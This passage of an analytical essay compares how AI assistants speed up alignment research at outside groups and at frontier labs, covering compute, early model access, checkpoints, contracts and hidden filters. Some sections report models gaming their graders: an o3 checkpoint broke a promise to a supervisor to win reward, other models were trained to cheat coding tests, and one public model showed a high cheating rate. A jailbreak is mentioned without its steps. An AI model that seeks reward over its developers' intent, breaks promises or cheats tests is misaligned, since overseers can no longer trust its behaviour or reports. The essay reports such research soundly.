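Kwa argues that the fixed mix is too pessimistic. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of their time and nothing could replace the other half, their code output could at most have doubled. With σ = 1, eight times the code implies a speed-up of √8, or about 2.83. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

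That estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing an eightfold increase in code by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. With that figure, a version of Kwa's model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code gives an estimate of 1.84 to 2.08. The model also assumes that people divide their time rationally, but they may be writing more code because it has become fun. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

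The best version for an outside group probably depends on how freely the group can change its plans. Amdahl's law is a fair approximation for a fellow in the middle of a project, but the flexible version suits a university group better.

Compute is another limit. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that Anthropic got its doubling from extra labour without compute becoming a bottleneck, which rules out the strongest claims that compute will hold research back. But outside groups have much smaller budgets. If agents let a fellow run experiments twice as fast at the same cost per experiment, a monthly compute budget would last two weeks.

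### The cost of checking

Neither version of the formula includes the time people spend checking whether the agent did what they asked. The best evidence on this comes from science in general. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. For someone who works 40 hours a week, saving seven hours is a speed-up of about 1.2, well below what METR's technical workers reported. Many of the scientists presumably do physical experiments that a language model can't speed up. The figure could still be too high, because the scientists estimated it themselves and because recruiting through online panels may have overrepresented frequent users, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.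 Google, which led the study with its subsidiary DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, sells AI.

Checking uses up part of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89 percent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its outputs, and that 46 percent spend more than a quarter. In the ten-week project, an agent with *s* = 3 saves four weeks. If checking takes a quarter of that, the project lasts seven weeks instead of six and the speed-up falls from 1.67 to 1.43. The fellows would have finished just as soon with an agent that was twice as fast and needed no checking.

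About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Codreanu and colleagues did not assess how good the untested hypotheses were, so the backlogs may have grown partly because AI makes it easy to produce mediocre ideas.

Alignment researchers should have less trouble with testing than biologists do. Computational fields can complete the whole research cycle digitally, according to Codreanu, interviewed in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), though they still need compute and good benchmarks. Checking is harder to avoid. In computer science it means reviewing code or a proof, which takes the attention of the same few people who are supposed to be thinking about the next experiment.

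How much checking people do depends on the task. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. This share isn't an error rate, because the scientists probably questioned some answers that were fine and left some wrong ones unquestioned.

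Dealing with errors in agent-written experiments can take much more time than sending a follow-up message. Neither Kane's nor Goodfire's account of such errors says how long people spent finding them. One of the few measurements comes from METR's 2025 trial, where developers spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Those developers knew their code very well, so fellows who are new to theirs would probably need longer.

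The speed-up also depends on when errors are found. Suppose the fellows in the ten-week example finish in six weeks and then find a bug that spoils all the results. Redoing the two weeks of assisted work brings the total to eight weeks and the speed-up to 1.25. If the flaw is in the design and they have to start again, the project takes twelve weeks, two more than doing it properly by hand.

### From software to alignment research

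In some respects, alignment projects suit assistants better than the work in METR's first trial did. Becker and colleagues say the slowdown they measured is compatible with substantial speed-ups on small new projects and in code that the programmer doesn't know. The flattery project is small and new, and its code only has to last until the paper is finished. A newcomer like Kane is also much less familiar with the code than a programmer who has worked on one codebase for five years.

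On the other hand, mistakes are easier to catch in software than in alignment research. The projects in METR's trial had strict reviewers, and code that passed review rarely contained errors. An alignment experiment can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a script might count a model's warm tone as flattery and report a large effect even though the model's medical advice was sound. No automated test would fail, so a fellow would have to read a sample of the answers to notice the problem.

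Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Anthropic's study of research sessions suggests a similar division of work. Researchers in its survey considered generating ideas and collecting data their most important tasks, according to the Korean summary, but they used Claude mostly for data analysis and writing.

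Assistants could make it harder to choose what to research. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that once hypotheses are easy to generate, the problem is deciding which ones to test, since each simulation or model call still costs money. Models can help with that decision, and Liao and colleagues found that scientists who are exploring research directions often ask AI to propose what to investigate. But about half of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said that AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work. In alignment, those projects would probably address problems with a ready-made score, like the ones on which Chen and colleagues' agents beat human researchers. Outside groups could then publish many more papers without learning much more about the failures that nobody knows how to score.

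If assistants make 50 to 70 percent of the work on an ordinary empirical project 2 to 20 times faster, and checking takes a quarter of the time saved, the overall speed-up is between about 1.2 and 2. This corresponds to a reliance of roughly 20 to 50 percent. These inputs are guesses, and a group that can change its mix of work might do better. For a theorist who uses AI for a tenth of the work, a threefold speed-up on that tenth gives an overall speed-up of only 1.07.

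## How outside groups compare with teams inside the labs

If an assistant made every alignment researcher twice as fast, outside groups would be as far behind the labs as before. One way to measure this gap is to divide what an in-house team (an alignment team at a frontier lab) can produce by what an outside group of the same size can produce. The gap varies greatly with the research question. It may be close to 1 for proving a theorem, which takes little besides people and a good model. But an outside group can't even start to study how a lab's own model changed during training without the lab's help.

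### Computing power and money for agents

Universities once trained many of the largest models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models. Of those in the top quarter for computing power relative to their contemporaries, academic labs built about 65 percent in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. The difference in everyday equipment was less extreme. Among 2,333 papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, groups with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other groups did.

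*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about the computing hardware they could use. They typically had access to four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Four of the newest GPUs, which cost about $130,000, could reproduce Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in eight days, while two desktop GPUs costing $4,000 needed 108 days.

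By that standard, a technical fellow at MATS now has plenty of compute. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that reserving eight A100s, a common data-centre GPU, on Amazon's cloud for five years costs about $650,000, or $1.86 per GPU-hour. At that rate, MATS's ceiling of $16,000 a month would pay for about 12 A100s running continuously. That is enough to train Pythia-1B five times a month, but training the 6.9-billion-parameter version once would cost about $27,000, and even that is a small model today. Outside groups therefore mostly fine-tune models that others have trained.

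The labs' supply of computing power has probably grown faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or roughly tenfold between spring 2024 and late 2026. The labs and their cloud partners presumably use most of those chips, but alignment teams get only some of them. *Release tension*, an article on why labs hold back models, says that the labs are short of computing power and have to ration it, and that Anthropic has limited how much customers can use Claude. An in-house alignment team has to compete with those customers and with the next training run. Anthropic's fellows get a compute budget slightly below MATS's maximum, so the gap in computing power may be small for newcomers, though permanent staff can presumably use much more.

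Money rarely limits the use of coding agents while a person supervises them. The 100-step session described earlier costs about $6 for input on GPT-6.2 Astra, plus about $4 if the model writes half of the 200,000 tokens. A fellow who spent nothing on experiments could run 1,600 such sessions a month on a $16,000 budget, or more than 50 a day. Kane, by comparison, could supervise two substantial experiments at once. The budget starts to matter when hundreds of agents work without anyone watching each one, or when the model costs more. Anthropic priced Claude Mythos Preview, its restricted model of April 2026, at five times the rate for its best public model. At five times Astra's price, the same budget would buy about ten sessions a day. A lab pays its own computing costs rather than the list price, although it can't rent out the chips its agents are using.

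### Earlier access to stronger models

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. A lab has strong reasons to deploy its best model this way, since it can automate its own work before competitors can buy access to the model.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card (its published safety assessment) that staff could use an early version from February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review. Some partner companies had it for several weeks before the announcement, according to a statement by Anthropic in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a critical post about the release. On April 7, six weeks after internal use began, more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain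 critical software received access to look for security flaws.

Most outside researchers waited until June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). By then Anthropic's staff had been using a model of that class for 15 weeks, longer than a MATS fellowship. In the system card, Anthropic describes the public Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with Mythos 5 available only to a few trusted partners.

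Other estimates of the head start vary. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, estimated that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* puts the head start at "months" for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Lab staff may spend part of that time with an unfinished model that is less pleasant to use than the released version. Selected customers sometimes get early access too, but only by days in the case of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026).

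Two months is a long time at the current pace. Since February 2024, the median top-ranked model has held first place for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's report on Epoch AI's ranking. Some internal models may never reach the public. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes one that is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and for internal use only, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

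METR's pilot gives a rough idea of how much such a lead speeds up work. Participants were 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Claude Opus 4.6, and the difference between those models is close to the difference between what Anthropic's staff and the public were using in March 2026. In the earlier ten-week project, an outside group whose assistant is three times as fast finishes in 6 weeks. An in-house team whose assistant is 1.8 times as fast as the outside group's finishes in about 5.1 weeks, so the lead alone makes the in-house team about 1.17 times as fast. That rises to about 1.42 times if both teams can freely shift their work towards whatever the assistant does well. These figures apply only while the lead lasts, and they rest on one engineering task.

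### Weights and training checkpoints

A researcher with a model's weights, its trained parameters, can examine what happens inside it, change it and train new copies. Outside groups can do this with open-weight models. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A model four months behind is good enough for much research on how language models work in general.

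In-house teams can also study the closed models themselves, including checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, needed four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3.

The run used reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can get high scores by doing what its developers intend, or by working out what the grader likes. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that the grader preferred one style of code and the developers preferred the opposite. Another copy read the reverse.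 If *R* is how often a copy uses a given style, the measure of reward-seeking is

*R*(grader likes the style, developers dislike it) − *R*(grader dislikes it, developers like it).

The researchers reported this difference on a log-odds scale so that behaviours already very common or very rare could still show a change. A large positive value means the model agrees with the grader.

They also ran the experiment with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

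An outside group could probably have afforded the training for the coding-style experiments, but it could not have bought the unfinished versions of o3, which OpenAI does not sell. The experiments covered four checkpoints, six pairs of authorities (such as grader against users), three features of style and both directions of the conflict, which makes 144 separately trained models. Each was trained on about 20 million tokens, or 2.9 billion in total. At the $25 per million that OpenAI charges customers to fine-tune GPT-4.1, that would cost about $72,000. This is only a rough guide, because the researchers retrained all of o3's parameters, which customers could never do. The evaluations would add a good deal to the cost, since each model went through about 300 runs on each of 14 tests, or roughly 600,000 runs in total. A nonprofit could still raise money on this scale.

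Apollo and OpenAI divided the work accordingly. Apollo's Alexander Meinke came up with the research direction, and his colleague Axel Højmark ran and coordinated the main experiments. OpenAI's Evgenia Nitishinskaya did most of the work on training and the supporting infrastructure.

Apollo could have done part of the study alone. The team tested its method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, that it had trained to please a particular authority using Tinker, a commercial training service. Redwood Research, another outside group, supplied two open-weight models that it had trained to cheat on coding tests. With these models, outside researchers could show that rewarding cheating in training makes a model pay more attention to its grader. They could also run their own reinforcement learning on an open-weight model and save checkpoints.

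They would then have to guess whether a lab's ordinary training does the same. That guess would probably be poor, because results differed widely between the two cheating models. On the simplest coding test, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Even with OpenAI's help, the main result covers only one training run of one model family. Nobody outside Anthropic or Google can repeat it on Claude or Gemini without those companies' agreement.

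Some in-house findings about closed models are equally hard to check. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including episodes where the model never mentioned grading. Outside researchers can't verify that figure, though they can try the technique on an open-weight model.

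### Engineers and unpublished knowledge

The gap is defined for teams of equal size, but an in-house team of five can also ask for help from the engineers who run the lab's computers. Besiroglu and colleagues considered this difference in support one of the causes of the divide. Running a large cluster takes dedicated staff, and a doctoral student usually works alone or in a small team.

Khandelwal and colleagues' benchmark suggests how much engineering help can speed up training. Training Pythia-1B on four A100s would take 41 days with default settings and 18 with the best combination of known efficiency methods, a bigger speedup than doubling the hardware would give. Finding the best combinations for a range of models and GPUs meant testing nearly 3,000 configurations over about 2,000 GPU-hours, but a lab can do that once and share the results with all its teams.

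Unpublished knowledge is harder to measure. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that companies may keep models, code and data to themselves so that competitors can't benefit, though they also publish to attract staff and build a reputation. Anthropic's redactions to METR's recent assessment are an example of withheld information.

Much of this knowledge is about what didn't work. Højmark and colleagues revised their training recipe and documents many times before the results were reliable, and they warn that if the method found nothing in a new model, the recipe might be to blame. A group starting from scratch would have to make some of the same mistakes, but it could avoid others because Højmark and Scheurer posted their practical lessons on LessWrong in May 2026, an example of how partnerships can also move knowledge out of a lab.

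### Whether assistants narrow the gap

Assistants arguably help outside groups more because in-house teams already have the engineering help that assistants supply. METR's pilot task, making a fine-tuning script run faster, is close to what Khandelwal and colleagues spent 2,000 GPU-hours on. A doctoral student with a coding agent can now attempt such work in a day.

The opposing argument is that the labs have better agents and can run more of them. Which effect is larger depends on what the agents do. Suppose that before anyone had assistants, an in-house team on the ten-week project needed three weeks of engineering instead of six because colleagues at the lab helped. The table shows what happens when both teams get an assistant that makes engineering three times as fast, and what happens when the in-house team's assistant is 1.8 times better than that.

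| | Outside group | In-house team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistants | 10 weeks | 7 weeks | 1.43 |
| Same assistant for both | 6 weeks | 5 weeks | 1.20 |
| Better assistant in-house | 6 weeks | 4.6 weeks | 1.32 |
| Better assistant in-house, which also halves reading and design | 6 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 2.35 |

Assistants that only do engineering narrow the gap, even if the lab's assistant is better. If the outside group's assistant makes engineering 3 times as fast, the lab's would have to make it 15 times as fast to bring the gap back to 1.43. The last row is different because the in-house model also does work that no other assistant can do yet. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that outside groups have less reason to worry about a lab coding faster than about a lab automating the thinking first.

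There is some evidence that AI agents have begun to do the thinking in research. In August 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved ten more significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in his *Archive for August, 2026*. In alignment, Chen and colleagues' automated researchers are an early example, though only on problems with a ready-made score. When agents can do the thinking, more spending on agents buys more ideas, so budgets matter more than they did when one person supervised two experiments.

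The filters that pass some requests to a weaker model can add to the difference. At Fable 5's launch, they covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training one model on another's output). Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that the filters would catch some legitimate work. Most alignment projects would never trigger them, but a study of subliminal learning might, because it trains a student model on a teacher model's output.

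### A proof and an experiment

The most impressive recent example of a small team catching up is a theoretical computer science paper, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which Khanna, Putterman and Song published on November 23, 2026. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cheapest way to lay cable between towns. "Linear time" means that the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the network, and "deterministic" means that the algorithm makes no random choices.

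Computer scientists already had a linear-time method that used randomness, and a deterministic one that was very slightly slower. The deterministic method was slower by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it hardly matters in practice, but removing it had been a major open problem for decades. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his wife Dana, also a computer scientist, spent about two years on the problem.

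The three researchers credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it. In a September 2025 passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, Aaronson had written that AI could help a researcher get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper. Fourteen months later, the three researchers had used a model that anyone can rent to do something that specialists had failed to do for decades. This is good evidence that a small group no longer needs a lab's staff to get a major result.

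The small team's success doesn't show that the gap with the labs has closed. On the same day, Anthropic published a proof that VP and VNP are different, a central conjecture about which algebraic formulas computers can evaluate efficiently, and OpenAI published its own proof a few hours later. Aaronson describes the problem as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous question in the field. Outside groups and labs can both now do things that were out of reach a year ago, but the labs still seem to be doing the harder ones. The small team also relied very heavily on AI, and if the main ideas came from the model, its reliance for this paper was close to 100 percent. How much the team depended on OpenAI in particular depends on whether an open-weight model could have produced the same ideas.

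Alignment researchers can expect less than mathematicians from the same model, because most of their experiments need far more computing than a proof does. A proof is text, so although the search for one may involve thousands of failed attempts, each costs only the tokens the model writes, and one correct attempt is enough. At $40 per million output tokens, MATS's monthly ceiling would buy 400 million tokens of attempts. A correct proof is valid whichever model found it, and checking it takes either expert time or a formal version in a language such as Lean, which an ordinary computer can verify.

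An experiment measures how often something happens, so researchers have to count the failures as well as the successes. With 300 runs per condition, about the number Højmark and colleagues used, a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many runs. Each additional model, prompt or control multiplies the total, and if the experiment requires training, each condition may need its own trained copy. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra had designed the reward-seeking study and written all of its code, someone would still have had to train 144 models and collect 600,000 results.

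The spanning-tree result is therefore most relevant to theoretical alignment research, such as the Alignment Research Center's search for mathematical explanations of neural networks. A small group with a good idea of what to prove might now keep up with any team in this area. It would still need a precise statement to prove, and many alignment problems don't have one.

### What outside groups contribute

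If an in-house team can do the same experiment sooner and on better models, it is fair to ask why outside groups should do it. In-house researchers can also use what they learn to change the next model, while an outside group has to persuade someone at the lab to read its paper. An hour of an in-house researcher's time may well do more to make models safer than an hour of an outside researcher's.

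Outside groups have less reason than the labs to want good news. Højmark and colleagues report that METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and recorded the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent setup. OpenAI's own staff could have found the same thing, but outsiders would have had less reason to trust a low rate reported by OpenAI than one reported by METR.

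The labs do publish embarrassing findings. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic admits that it found oversights late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model, and that its judgments of what models can do increasingly rest on subjective assessment. The second admission supports more outside evaluation, because whether the evaluator works for the company selling the model matters much more when the answer depends on judgment than when a score settles it. Anthropic seems to agree, since it also had outside groups, including government bodies, test the model.

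Outside researchers also ask questions that a company has little reason to ask. *Silent Revision*, the study of how AI developers quietly changed their safety commitments, would have been an awkward project for an employee of one of those developers. Besiroglu and colleagues expect academic research in general to be more varied than industry research, which concentrates on what can become a product. The difference is less obvious in alignment, where in-house teams publish plenty of work that isn't aimed at a product and many fellows choose from lists of projects that lab staff wrote. But outside groups have started important lines of research, such as Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere later found that training that rewards cheating can also make a model misbehave in unrelated situations.

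Replication may be the least glamorous contribution outside groups make. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an influential image model from 2021. Researchers first credited its success to the way it compared images with text, but controlled experiments about three years later showed that this method mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that research would be more competitive and diverse if smaller groups could run such experiments too. Smaller groups can do so if a developer releases the model. After Google published the language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers that studied it or its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Højmark and colleagues used Redwood's two models as an independent test of their method, because the people who designed the measurement had not trained them.

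Finally, outside groups train people. Universities and fellowships give newcomers their first research project, and the labs then hire many of them, as Anthropic does with its own fellows. This helps the field as a whole, but outside groups lose experienced people to the teams they are trying to keep up with. Comparing groups of equal size doesn't capture that loss, because a nonprofit whose two best engineers leave for a lab may have the same headcount a year later but much less experience.

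A lab that hires outside researchers also loses their independent view, if it wanted one. OpenAI, for example, already had the o3 checkpoints and the engineers to train them, but the idea of testing the checkpoints for reward-seeking in this way came from Apollo.

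## How suppliers control access, and what that does to independence

OpenAI gave Apollo Research permission to study unfinished versions of o3. Few outside researchers ask for such access, but they need a supplier's permission for ordinary work too. They accept a contract when they open an account, and the supplier can enforce it by blocking certain requests, passing them to a weaker model or closing the account. The supplier can also withdraw a model from all its customers at once. Prices and usage limits matter less to a group with a budget, which can usually pay for the usage it needs.

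### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones. Anthropic's commercial customers may not use Claude "to train competing AI models" without its express approval, and may not "reverse engineer or duplicate" its services, according to a May 2026 record by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such contracts. Anthropic used the same wording in its July terms for schools. OpenAI, in its July education terms, bars users from using its models' output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". It also bans business customers from "model extraction or stealing attacks", which copy a model by questioning it systematically.

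Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit customers from developing models that compete with the API or trying to "reverse engineer, extract or replicate" any part of it. ConductAtlas found both bans still in place in May 2026. Google changed the terms again in June, but only to recommend a different interface, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* (2026).

Few alignment researchers want to compete with these companies, but some of their experiments closely resemble what the contracts forbid. In the flattery project, the two fellows might ask Claude to write 5,000 flattering replies and then fine-tune an open-weight model on them. They would be using Claude to train an AI model, and whether that breached the contract would depend on what counts as "competing". Anthropic would be very unlikely to object to a small model that flatters people about their health,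 because it would not attract customers. A nonprofit that used Claude's answers to train a safer general assistant, and released it so that others could check the result, would be much closer to a breach.

OpenAI has allowed some exceptions. In a 2024 copy of its business terms held by the reseller Carahsoft, customers could use output to develop models meant mainly to "categorize, classify, or organize" data. That would cover a small model that labels answers as flattering or not, but probably not a model that writes the flattering answers. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement also has a "Permitted Exception" to the ban on competing models. Neither exception is specifically for research.

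Other clauses affect how researchers run their tests. OpenAI's education terms forbid users to bypass its "protective measures or safety mitigations", which is what someone does when testing a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. They also forbid users to extract output automatically. A team that wants to send thousands of questions can pay for the API instead, but the chat app, which most people use, may behave differently. The team might have to type the questions by hand to find out how much ChatGPT flatters ordinary users.

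The bans on reverse engineering could apply to evaluators who want their tests to look realistic. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and used them to reconstruct the assistant's tools. They did this for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models in collaboration with Anthropic. A doctoral student who did the same without an agreement with Anthropic might be breaking the company's terms of use.

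*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they apply to academic research, and found that some were much stricter than others. A project that runs the same test on all five companies' models therefore has to satisfy the strictest terms on each point.

In practice, researchers regularly publish experiments of this kind. The study of subliminal learning is an example, but Anthropic's fellows worked on it, and they could ask the company whether it objected. Independent researchers with the same idea have to guess whether it would object, and cautious ones may choose a different project.

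### Suspended accounts and withdrawn models

A supplier can enforce these terms without suing, by closing the customer's account. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's Commercial Terms say it may suspend or end a customer's access without liability for the interruption. A team that has fine-tuned models on a supplier's computers would lose those models along with its account.

OpenAI's help pages for its research credits include the question "I think my account got banned because of the research I was doing". OpenAI replies that it supports responsible safety research but that its policies still apply. Researchers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal through its help centre. OpenAI probably included the question because people had asked it, so some safety researchers have presumably lost their accounts. There seems to be no public record of how many, or of how their appeals ended.

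The better-known cases of lost access involve companies. According to the blog AI Hackers, Anthropic cut off nearly all the capacity it supplied to the coding-tool company Windsurf in June 2025, with less than a week's notice, and revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API that August. Windsurf responded by asking its users to bring their own Claude accounts. A small nonprofit that lost its account would have fewer options and get much less press coverage.

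Access can depend as much on where researchers live as on what they study. Google allows customers to use the Gemini API only in certain regions, and Anthropic also has a policy on supported regions. When Anthropic launched free credits for scientists, it excluded applicants from countries including China, Russia and Iran, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*. Even with an excellent project, an alignment researcher in Tehran can have no lawful way to buy access to the model they want to study.

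In June 2026, researchers everywhere lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Anthropic had released the model on June 9. On June 12, the US government banned non-US citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were US citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. It restored access on July 1, after building a system to detect such jailbreaks.

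People who used Fable 5 as an assistant could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which they had been using until three days earlier. Those who were studying Fable 5 had three days of data and no way to collect more. Switching to OpenAI wouldn't have given them its newest model either, at least in the last few days of June. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26 but let only a small group of trusted partners use it at first, at the government's request.

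Anthropic now checks the identity of customers who apply for some of its restricted services. If it checked every customer, it could respond to a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. That would be better for American researchers but possibly worse for foreign ones, because a company that kept most of its revenue would have less reason to restore their access quickly.

The terms of access also changed after Fable 5 came back. For about a week, subscribers to several plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it. After July 7 they had to buy credits to use it, as Anthropic had announced when it restored the model. A fellow with a compute budget could absorb the cost, but it would have been an unwelcome surprise for someone living on savings.

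Planned retirements give researchers more time, but they still stop outsiders from checking old results by repeating experiments, as will happen when OpenAI shuts o3 down. OpenAI presumably keeps a copy, so if someone then disputes a paper that criticised o3, only OpenAI's employees will be able to rerun the experiments and settle the dispute.

### The hidden filter in Fable 5

Suppliers can also limit what a model will do for a researcher without taking away the account or the model. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it described a new kind of limit in the system card. Anthropic would reduce Claude's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building training pipelines or designing AI chips. Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic wrote that recent models could speed up their own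 development, and that it did not want to help the companies most willing to break its ban on competing models.

Users would not have known when this happened. They see a notice when the cybersecurity and biology filters have a weaker model answer, but here Fable 5 itself would have given a worse answer. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Fortune, 2026), but the affected requests wouldn't have been spread evenly across users. Most customers never train a model, while an empirical alignment group may do it every week. Someone asking for help with a fine-tuning job on 32 GPUs has much the same engineering questions as someone training a rival to Claude, but on a smaller scale.

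The secrecy could have distorted the results of research as well as slowing it down. If an outside evaluator had tested how well Fable 5 could automate AI research and triggered the hidden limits, they would have measured a deliberately weakened model and underreported the real model's capabilities. That error is particularly bad in a safety test because it makes the model seem safer than it is.

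Critics raised similar worries about benchmarking and public-interest research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the plan "shockingly hostile". Anthropic apologised within two days of the release and promised to make the limits visible, according to a WIRED report cited in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The model would now either refuse such a request or pass it to a less capable model, and tell the user which, according to the article *Behold Mythos!*. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

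Visible filters are much easier to work with, but they still rule out some projects. More than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to a weaker model, according to early Anthropic figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But that average doesn't help a group that studies what the filter looks for. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Alignment researchers do some of that work, for example when they test whether an agent will break out of a restricted environment or hide a weakness in the code it writes. The Anthropic fellows whose agents searched blockchain contracts for vulnerabilities would probably need special approval to repeat the study on Fable 5.2.

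### Who may use Claude Mythos 5.2

Claude Mythos 5.2 is the least restricted version of Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2. It lacks Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Customers can get access through one programme for security work and another for the life sciences, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page mentions no equivalent for alignment research. This is a minor problem for most alignment projects, because a team testing for flattery or deception can use Fable 5.2 and will rarely trigger a filter. It mainly causes difficulty for teams whose experiments involve hacking.

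Their best route is the security programme, which has three tiers. An independent researcher can apply for the lowest, Defense Access, with a paid subscription, a passport or similar document, and possibly a live selfie. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page gives a two-day target for decisions. Members may use Defense Access for tasks such as analysing malware and confirming that a vulnerability is real, but not for developing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a vulnerability.

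That requires Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations and covers up to 75 people. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. The requirements are written for companies with a security department and firms that test other companies' defences. A small testing firm must have been in business for a year, employ at least two people with recognised certificates in offensive security, and show a recent report or client reference. A five-person alignment nonprofit might meet none of these requirements, even if it knows a great deal about how agents misbehave. The highest tier, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government, is for teams that test systems such as power grids.

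Approval normally covers security work on the applicant's own code and infrastructure, and independent bug hunting. A simulated company that researchers build for an experiment is arguably their own infrastructure, but they would have to persuade a reviewer of that. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety. This especially matters to evaluators because a test for deception loses its value if the developer trains on the questions. Anthropic's Commercial Terms forbid it from training on customers' content, so the risk may be small. But evaluators cannot check whether Anthropic complies, so they must rely on the promise of the company they are evaluating.

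### Models that refuse to help with safety research

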